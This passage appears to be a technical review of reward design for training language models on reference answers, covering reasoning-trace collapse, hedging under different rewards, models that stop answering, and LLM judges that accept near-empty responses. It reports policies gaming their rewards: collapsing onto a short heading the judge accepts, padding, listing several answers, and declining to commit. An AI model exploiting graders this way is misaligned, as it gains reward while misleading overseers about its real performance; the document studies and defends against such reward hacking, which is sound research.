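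The results for long answers were very different. Each cell below gives perplexity, then trace length. Trace length includes formatting tokens, which make up all five tokens under SFT.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
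| Average log-probability | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
| SFT, no trace | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

On proofs, the log-probability reward cut Llama's trace from 474 tokens to about 9, and its perplexity was 3.04, the same as with SFT. Nearly every other reward had the same effect. The exception was the plain probability, which barely changed either model on proofs because the probability of a whole proof is practically zero after any trace. On Alpaca it did change both models, improving Qwen and worsening Llama, perhaps because some of the answers there are short enough to have a measurable probability.

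Collapse raised the reward, so it may be an exploit in the sense used here, depending on whether the models also got better at writing proofs. Perplexity can't settle this because, like the reward, it measures how well a model predicts the expert's text. On that measure, though, training with traces did no better than SFT, which took less compute.

### Shorter traces score higher at the start

A model that has had little practice in putting a reasoning trace before an expert's proof may predict the proof better without one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that their initial models assigned a higher probability to the expert's proof when it came straight after the question than when the model's own trace came in between.

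They also measured whether longer traces scored worse. For each of 100 random questions, they generated 1,000 traces with the untrained Llama model and correlated trace length with the log-probability of the reference. Pooling all the traces for the proofs gave a slightly positive correlation near zero. Within questions, the correlation was clearly negative on average. The within-question correlation matters more because an advantage compares a trace only with other traces for the same question.

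The correlations match what happened in training fairly well. For log-probability on MATH, the correlation was also negative, and trace length dipped during training. For plain probability on MATH, the correlation within questions was slightly positive, and trace length did not dip.

In an apparent contradiction, Yu and colleagues found that their average-probability reward had a mean correlation of only −0.06 with response length, and that the correlation was statistically significant for 8% of prompts. But their analysis of reward quality used eight responses per prompt. If the length analysis did too, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a weak tendency that builds up over thousands of updates. Their questions also came from non-proof datasets.

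The negative correlation explains why the trace starts to shrink, but not why it grows back on mathematics and stays short on proofs. The most likely explanation seems to be that reasoning raises the reward more on mathematics. A MATH answer is a number or a short expression that the model often cannot guess, so a trace that works it out earns a much higher reward than no trace. Once the model has adapted to the format, that gain can make the traces longer again. The perplexities in the table show no sign of a comparable gain on proofs.

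### Does the supervised part overpower the other?

With a long reference, the supervised part learns from hundreds of known tokens at every step, while the part that reinforces the trace has only a noisy comparison between four samples. The policy might therefore learn to predict the proof directly from the question before its traces become useful. Dividing the reward by the reference's length does not help because it shrinks both parts by the same factor, and training with the average log-probability reward collapsed just as far.

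Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this idea, and the idea that the mere presence of a trace hurts at first, in a "warm-start" experiment. They had the initial Llama model write traces for the proof questions, then fine-tuned it on the question, trace and expert answer, applying the loss only to the answer. This taught the model to predict proofs when a trace was present without changing how it wrote traces. They then ran the usual training with the log-probability, average log-probability and JEPO rewards.

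With the warm start, the trace still became shorter, but it settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5, so part of the collapse comes from the model's initial difficulty with traces. Perplexity stayed close to that of SFT, however, so the remaining reasoning wasn't useful. Stronger KL penalties and penalties for short traces also preserved length without making the reasoning useful, and they lowered the likelihood.

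Lowering the weight of the supervised part does not always help either. Tang and colleagues varied this weight on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on proofs. With a weight of 0.01, the model improved much more slowly on held-out proofs, and with a weight of zero it levelled off at a worse likelihood. On MATH, however, weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. They suspect that on short answers a strong supervised part makes the model memorize the answer regardless of the trace, while for a proof the trace is a rough outline and the model still has to learn to write the rest.

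### Long traces are hard to tell apart

Credit assignment, or working out which tokens in a trace helped, gets harder as the trace gets longer. Short traces might therefore improve first, with long ones catching up later. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer this explanation but point out two weaknesses. It does not explain why the dip on mathematics appeared with log-probability and not with plain probability. And if the policy only needed more time, forcing the trace to stay long should eventually have helped, but in their runs it did not.

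*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that the reward signal itself weakens. It measures the probability of the reference after traces of different lengths, on MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions. As traces grew longer, the rewards for correct and wrong answers became more similar, and the variance of rewards within a group of traces fell.

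Their explanation begins with an identity:

$$\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)=\log\pi(z,a^*\mid x)-\log\pi(z\mid x)$$

Long model-generated texts tend to have a predictable average log-probability per token. If length alone nearly fixes both terms on the right, it also nearly fixes their difference, and the content of the trace hardly matters. The proof also assumes that whatever is specific to a single trace becomes similar across long traces, which for traces of equal length is almost the same as the conclusion. An expert's answer also may not behave like text the model would have generated. The measurements are therefore more persuasive than the theorem.

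If these findings also hold for proofs, they would explain why training doesn't lengthen traces again after they shrink. Small reward differences between long traces would be mostly noise, which GRPO would magnify by dividing by the spread of the rewards. The findings do not explain why traces shrink in the first place. In fact, Kao and colleagues describe traces that get longer during training. Their method, which adds a penalty for unnecessary length, beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 percentage points. VeriFree's responses also grew, from 618 to 856 tokens on MMLU-Pro.

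### A long answer may leave the trace nothing to do

Lastly, Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model can reason inside its layers while writing a long answer. A three-token answer leaves very little room for this, so the model needs a written trace.

Reasoning may shrink because the policy can read the expert's reasoning while being graded on it. When the policy scores token 200 of a proof, it has the expert's first 199 tokens in front of it. These may contain the key construction or the choice of induction variable, which a good trace would otherwise have supplied. A trace could then help mainly with the few tokens where the expert makes a decision.

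*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It found that most tokens in reference answers are easy to predict, even for a model trained with SFT, and a few are very uncertain. An average over tokens mostly reflects the easy ones, which the model can predict well with an empty trace. But the log-probability reward penalizes a badly predicted token much more heavily, and it collapsed on proofs too, so the averaging cannot be the whole cause.

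Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose building datasets with answers ranging from short to long, to see whether the reasoning trace disappears at a particular length. That would directly test the idea that the answer itself contains the reasoning. It would also help to compare long answers that include an explanation with equally long ones that only list results, since only the first kind contains the reasoning.

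### Collapse in other 2026 experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues partially replicated this result. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a general instruction dataset. With their own version of RLPR, both Llama models' traces quickly became short and repetitive, and a language model grader gave them consistently low marks.

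Yu and colleagues tested RLPR with three prompts on VeriFree's data, where the references are very short, and response length stayed steady. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw the same contrast under a single reward, average token probability, where traces stayed over 300 tokens long on MATH but were about 9 tokens long on proofs. The length of the reference seems to matter more than which team wrote the code.

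But Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained models on the same data with three rewards under which the traces stayed long. Each reward subtracts the score of an empty trace and counts any negative result as zero. One uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of the average, and the other two give more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly without a trace. The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks.

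| Training | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| RLPR, re-implemented | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weighted towards hard tokens ($-\log p$) | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

RLPR still beat SFT on the 8B model despite its collapse in training. Much of the advantage came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where even a little reasoning helps. RLPR scored 65.0 there and SFT scored 29.0.

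The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, so it ranks the traces for any one question in the same order as a reward whose traces collapsed in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments. Something else in the recipe must explain the different result. The cut-off at zero is a plausible candidate, because if every early trace does worse than no trace, they all get a reward of zero and shorter traces have no advantage. The supervised part also teaches the model to predict answers with a trace present, much as the warm start did. However, RLPR's published method includes the same cut-off, and its traces collapsed in this replication. The batches were also much larger, the data was different, and the models had not been instruction-tuned, so the experiments do not isolate a cause.

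### A longer run that passed supervised training

The best evidence that collapse is not inevitable on proofs comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from a cleaned set of about 58,000. At both sizes, JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than SFT after the same number of passes over the data, and its final predictions were also better.

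Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to compute. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with 64 or 128 questions per update instead of 8 and a learning rate 25 times lower. Low learning rates and large batches should help if the reinforcement signal is weak and noisy, because they give it time to accumulate before the supervised part changes the model much. Tang and colleagues also used larger models and applied a formatting penalty and a small KL penalty from the beginning.

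It is less clear whether JEPO beat SFT because its traces contained useful reasoning. In SFT, the model trains on the same question and proof on every pass, while in JEPO the proof follows a different set of traces each time. Tang and colleagues note that this adds diversity to the training, and diversity alone can reduce overfitting. Training a model with traces from unrelated questions would separate the two effects. If that model also beat SFT, JEPO's improvement would have little to do with reasoning.

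## When does a model gain by hedging between answers?

A policy that is unsure of the answer can hedge by spreading its probability over several answers, giving different ones on different attempts. It can also list several answers in one response, or decline to commit by saying "I don't know" or avoiding the question. Whether the policy gains from any of these depends on how the reward treats uncertainty.

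### One uncertain answer under each reward

Suppose a policy has narrowed the answer to a question down to A or B. On questions like this one, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy assigns to A.

Under exact matching, the expected reward is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$. Always saying A earns 0.6, while splitting the answers 60/40 earns 0.52. The plain probability reward gives the same figures.

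The log-probability reward has an expected value of

$$0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q=0.6$, where it equals −0.67. A policy that gave A a probability of 0.99 would get −1.85, and one that ruled out B would get minus infinity. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. Exact matching is not proper, because it rewards exaggerated confidence.

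JEPO scores a group of traces together, so a model can hedge by committing to answer A in one trace and answer B in another, instead of hedging within each trace.

Writing "A or B" as the final answer gains nothing under a likelihood reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the policy's own answer. Hedging can affect the reward from overlap metrics and judges, which score that answer. The table gives expected rewards when the scorer considers only the answers named.

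| Reward | Always A | A 60%, B 40% | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Recall (share of the reference covered) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Matches divided by the longer list | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Judge that accepts any response containing the reference | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

F1 penalizes an extra answer, but a model still scores higher on average by listing two answers whenever the second is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. Jiang and colleagues instead divide the number of matching keywords by the length of the longer list. Applied to answers, this removes the incentive to hedge, because the expected score for listing two is the average of their probabilities, which can't exceed the larger one. A learned critic could probably distinguish "A or B" from an expert's answer if the experts in its data always commit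 to one.

### Calibration or hedging?

If the scoring-rule argument is right, a model trained with log-probability rewards should be about as accurate as one trained by exact matching when both always take their most probable next token (greedy decoding), but less accurate when both sample from their full distributions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this in all four pairings of model and short-answer dataset. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with sampling.

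| Model and data | Exact-match checker | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

The checker-trained models score almost the same whether or not they sample, so they have put nearly all their probability on one answer. The log-probability models lose between 9 and 14 points when they sample. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this explains why Tang and colleagues got poor results on MATH with log-probability rewards.

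Average token probability was in between every time, at 38.4% for sampled answers from Llama on MATH. For one-token answers, it should sharpen the model as much as plain probability does. The difference may come from longer answers, where the average scores each token as if the model had already written the earlier ones correctly.

Whether the spread is a fault depends on how people use the model. It is useful as a forecast, since a doctor weighing two diagnoses would want to know that the second has a 40% probability. A model that gives the right answer some probability is also never, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues put it, "confidently wrong". But a user who gets a single sampled reply receives B four times in ten, with no sign that the model gave A a higher probability. If the reward is meant to measure the accuracy of sampled replies, the policy has gained reward while its replies got worse.

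The accuracy figures don't prove that the models are calibrated, because a badly calibrated model could show the same gap. Testing calibration would mean checking, for example, whether answers given a probability of 0.4 are right 40% of the time.

Greedy decoding recovers the lost accuracy when each answer has one standard form, as most mathematics answers do. It is less reliable for prose answers, which can be worded in several ways. Suppose that on the warfarin question from earlier, a policy gives "decreases", "falls" and "weakens" a probability of 0.2 each, and "increases" 0.4. The right meaning has a total probability of 0.6, but greedy decoding outputs "increases".

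### Listing answers in front of a judge

Controlled training experiments on listing answers seem scarce. The closest case comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trained models to predict what a person would say next, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. Some models learned to put several possible replies in parentheses, write at great length, and repeat recent turns word for word. The researchers filtered out some simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but these changes led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training.

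*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a related effect in a more controlled setting. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to explain the decisions of access rules written as code. Its rewards came from seven checkers, each with a deliberate fault in one stage of its scoring, while an exact checker measured its true performance. One resulting policy padded its output, but the padding did not show in its overall F1 score. Faults that did not change the ranking of responses did no harm.

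Graders can also give credit to responses that never choose an answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe a grader built at Huawei for questions about images. For criteria that a program can check, the grader extracts the answer from the response without seeing the correct answer, and the program compares the two. The team wrote 250 responses that reasoned about the question, sometimes mentioning the correct answer several times, but omitted the final choice. The grader's false positive rate on these was 11.5%. It rose to 15.7% when the grader could see the correct answer, probably because the grader sometimes copied it. The test used fixed responses, so it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to write them.

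### Declining to commit

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and the model almost stopped answering. The reward combined the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Like an overlap reward, it favors responses that sound like an expert's, though it doesn't compare them with a reference. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, so chance accuracy is 50%.

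| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model still knew the law, because the 65.7% accuracy among answered questions comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54% to 20% (one correct out of five).

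Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to this reward. Their proof assumes that a response can earn just as much without an answer as with one, and that responses that commit to an answer are sometimes short. The first assumption nearly gives the result by itself, because it means that giving an answer can't raise the maximum reward.

However, many answers may have been cut off, rather than the model having learned to avoid answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet separate truncation from a learned preference. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle it. Either way, the policy raised its reward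 and became less useful, but truncation would make this length drift rather than hedging. They also trained only one model, with one random seed.

Their proposed fixes include asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit. They also suggest rewarding correct answers. That reward would have to be more than about 2 points for a short correct answer to compete, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under their existing reward, while late training batches averaged about 1.0.

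### What a safe response has to pay

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a rule for when a policy gives up on real attempts. Some responses earn a fixed payment $b$ because nobody checks them. An attempt earns $r$ if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability $p$. If $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group are safe ones, and the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, the expected advantages are

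$$A_{\text{safe}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

The sign depends only on whether $pr$ exceeds $b$, so attempts should survive when $pr/b>1$.

They applied the rule to "I don't know" answers on school mathematics. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" when $p-(1-p)\lambda>0$. The threshold is therefore $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. For the policy that is 60% sure of A, the threshold is 1.5.

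Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the penalty threshold at 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, it declined 1% and 3% of held-out problems in two runs. At four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under Chow's rule, a model declines only the questions it is likely to get wrong, but training produced something closer to a single choice, to answer or to decline, for all questions.

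At 1.25 times the threshold, the model still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy when answering had risen past 75%, enough to make answering worthwhile at that penalty. The race in the title is between attempts improving and the safe response replacing them. Attempts can persist below the threshold if they improve first.

The safe response can also be a bluff. In a task about faulty programs, "correct" earned $b$ without a check, while "buggy" earned $r$ only with an input that made the program fail. Across seven experimental conditions, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the honest "buggy" answer almost gone. But too high a reward for "buggy" made models worse at recognizing working programs. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of them, down from 80% and 74% before training. The experiments subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation,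 and Bottman and Oblomkov note that standard GRPO would shift the threshold.

A judge that sometimes accepts vague answers sets $b$ unintentionally. If the Huawei grader's 11.5% acceptance rate held during training, a non-committal response would get an average reward of about 0.115, and committing to an answer would have a higher expected reward whenever the policy's chance of being right was above 11.5%. Hedging would therefore help mainly on very hard questions. But a policy might find a style of hedging that the grader accepts much more often than average.

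This fits what *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports about other exploits, such as answering with only the words "Thought process:". In its GRPO runs, policies exploited judges only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only rewarded response in its group. The first trick to spread was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Hedging should be an early candidate by this measure, because models already hedge when unsure.

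### When only one wording counts

Rewards tied to a single reference can also err in the opposite direction, by penalizing valid alternatives. If the reference says "decreases", a likelihood reward falls as the policy shifts probability from that word to "falls". In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that RLPR's average-probability reward overfits the policy to the reference's wording in this way. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give some evidence of harm, since RLPR training lowered the model's score on a writing benchmark from 66.3 to 53.5.

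DARL adds a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference. Let $r(a)$ be the average token probability of the policy's own answer after its trace, and $r(a^*)$ that of the reference. With $\Delta r=\max(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0)$, the reward is

$$\bar r=0.99\,r(a^*)+0.01\,\Delta r\quad\text{if }\Delta r\le r(a^*)/10$$

and $0.99\,r(a^*)$ otherwise. The reasoning is that if the policy finds both answers about equally likely after the same trace, they probably mean the same thing. The allowed difference grows as the policy becomes more confident in the reference.

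| Average score | RLPR | DARL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, six reasoning benchmarks | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing | 37.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six reasoning benchmarks | 38.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing | 37.0 | 43.5 |

Llama's writing score rose to 71.6, above its starting score. To test diversity directly, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers. They checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand and found them all valid. The DARL model gave higher probability than the RLPR model to both the originals and the rewordings.

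The bonus probably explains only part of the improvement. It is at most 0.001, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues tested setting its weight to zero, which should turn the method back into RLPR. On three of the general benchmarks, the Qwen model still averaged 59.2, compared with about 52.8 for the RLPR model and 62.6 for full DARL. About two thirds of the improvement therefore remained without the bonus and must come from some other difference between the runs. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised its average by only 1.2 points.

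The bonus can also reward wrong answers. In the thirteen-word warfarin reference, suppose the policy gives every word a probability of 0.9. Replacing "decreases" with "increases", which has a probability of 0.1, lowers the average only to 0.84, close enough to earn the bonus. A policy that gives almost equal probability to two short answers would likewise earn slightly more for writing the wrong one.

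## Why do judges that hold the right answer accept wrong ones?

A judge can recognize a paraphrase that a likelihood reward would penalize, but it makes mistakes too, usually by accepting wrong answers. It generates its verdict as the next word after a prompt, and it may not compare the response with the reference answer even when the prompt includes one. Several widely used judges often accept responses that contain no answer, and a policy can learn to write such responses.

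### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest setup, the judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the response, and the reward $r$ is 1 if the judge outputs YES and 0 if it outputs NO.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to compare only the final answer with the reference, ignore superficial formatting, and output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. These instructions already require a NO for an empty response.

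*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that judges both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, but lean towards accepting. On 500 competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Exceptions include a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

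A lenient judge does limited harm if its errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate, $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and $r^*$ the true verdict, 1 or 0. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. With the judge's figures above, a correct answer still earns 0.50 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favors correct answers, but less strongly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without flips.

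The formula no longer applies when the errors depend on something the policy can reproduce. In another surveyed experiment, the checker also accepted any response containing one particular word. The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

### A run that collapsed onto one phrase

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions drawn from the web, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Partway through, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, but the judge kept giving them positive rewards.

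The trained policy then responded to 5,000 other questions. In 94.26% of cases it wrote only the same two-word heading, with no reasoning after it. In most of the others it wrote a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

According to Lyu and colleagues, such a response gains probability when the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time therefore beats honest attempts unless the policy already gets about 90% of the questions right.

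The same condition explains the earlier finding that exploitation appeared only on hard problems. The judges accepted exploits equally often on hard and easy problems (14.7%), but they accepted only about a fifth of all responses to hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

### Ten responses, five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by submitting each of ten near-empty responses as the answer to every question in five test sets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were short phrases that typically introduce a solution, some of them not in English. None contained an answer, so every YES from a judge was a false positive.

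The test sets were 6,000 multi-subject exam questions, 5,000 open-domain questions from the NaturalReasoning collection, and three mathematics sets of increasing difficulty (GSM8K, MATH and AIME). The table gives false positive rates in percent, averaged over the ten responses. The last column is the highest rate for any one response on any one test set.

| Judge | Exams | Open-domain | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
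|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
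| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

For training, the last column matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one response that works. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, looks fairly safe on average but accepted one of the phrases on 87% of the AIME problems.

Banning known phrases does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones with embeddings close to those of the known phrases. GPT-4o accepted the six they tried between 5% and 26% of the time, depending on the test set. In two training runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy began exploiting a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later.

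### Ordinary accuracy tests miss the weakness

Qwen2.5-72B is a good judge by the usual measures. It was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a public test of judges that compare answers with references. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. But these tests consist of real attempts at an answer, so they don't measure how well a judge handles a response that gives up after two words.

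Training a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned version judged the policy's own answers correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original. But it accepted two near-empty responses on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

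### Does the judge compare, or solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4, acting as the judge, sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question itself, and compared its own solution with the reference. If the two matched, it could write YES regardless of the response. They suggest that large models tend to do this.

In a test of Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the false positive rate did not change steadily with size. It was lowest for the 0.5B model, which hardly agreed with human graders (kappa 0.10). It rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. A possible explanation is that the smallest model rejects anything that looks different from the reference answer, the next two accept loose resemblance, the middle two compare the answers properly, and the largest two solve the problem themselves.

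Removing the question from the prompt partly tests this explanation, because a judge needs to see the question to solve it. Each cell gives the average false positive rate with the question, then without it.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 51.4 → 4.9 | 9.0 → 0.2 |
| Open-domain | 62.3 → 50.1 | 15.2 → 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 0.0 | 12.8 → 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 2.8 | 22.1 → 6.1 |
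| AIME | 54.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 0.0 |

The effect is very large on mathematics. The 72B judge's results also fit the explanation, since it accepted wrong responses most often on GSM8K, where it can solve nearly every problem, and less often on AIME. But the Llama judges' results fit poorly. Llama-3-8B accepted 82.0% of the near-empty responses on AIME, though a model of that size can solve few AIME problems.

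A simpler possibility is that the judge outputs YES because the question and the reference answer plausibly belong together, without solving the problem. Removing the question would prevent this too. Pairing a near-empty response with a plausible but wrong reference answer could distinguish the two explanations. A judge that solves the problem should output NO, while a judge that reacts to any plausible pair should often still output YES.

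Removing the question is practical only when two answers can be compared on their own, as numbers can. In the warfarin example, "Blood clots more readily" matches the reference only if the judge is told the question is about a drug that slows clotting. If the reference is "C" and the response gives the text of option C, the judge needs the list of options. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the question for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere. Removing the question helped the 72B judge least on open-domain questions, where it would also be riskiest.

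Withholding the question from the judge isn't a complete defence, even on mathematics. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted one of the phrases on 12% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test, but accepted the same phrase on 86% of 471 mathematics problems in Lyu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompt wording and different problems, so it is unclear which caused the gap.

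### Reasoning step by step and taking a vote

Earlier research found that judges without a reference do better if they reason before the verdict and if the trainer takes the majority of several verdicts. Zhao and colleagues tried both together, with five verdicts per response, on four judges and five test sets. The false positive rate rose in 8 of the 20 combinations of judge and test set. It rose on every test set for Qwen2.5-7B, including from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and fell on every test set for Llama-3-8B.

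Reasoning lets a judge solve the problem itself, which may be why the rates on GSM8K ended so high, at 78% or more for all four judges. Voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more likely, so it reinforces an error that the judge makes most of the time. If each verdict on an empty response is independently YES with probability 0.6, the majority of five is YES 68% of the time, and with probability 0.4 it is YES only 32% of the time. The experiment did not test reasoning and voting separately.

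### Training the judge to reject empty answers

The most successful remedy was more training data. Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 judged responses that Su and colleagues had used to train their judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. A typical one was a statement that solving the problem requires finding the average of the donations. None of the ten test responses appeared in this data.

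A Qwen2.5-7B judge fine-tuned on the combined data had an average false positive rate of 0.1%, with a maximum of 2.9%. The 32B version averaged 0.8%, with a maximum of 5.4%. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed high, and the 7B judge agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.90.

But most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 training examples, not the 20,000 truncated solutions. Su and colleagues' judge, the same 7B model trained on only the original examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. The truncated solutions mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as a rate of about 11% for some responses on the open-domain questions.

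Zhao and colleagues tested these judges only on fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a different team's test during GRPO training, with one policy and one judge. Without protection, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on tokens known to fool it cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all collapses of this kind. But when the team searched again, they found new tokens that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

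A small specialized verifier did well in both kinds of test. xVerify is a half-billion-parameter model that labels short answers as correct or incorrect. It accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 test responses on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in training.

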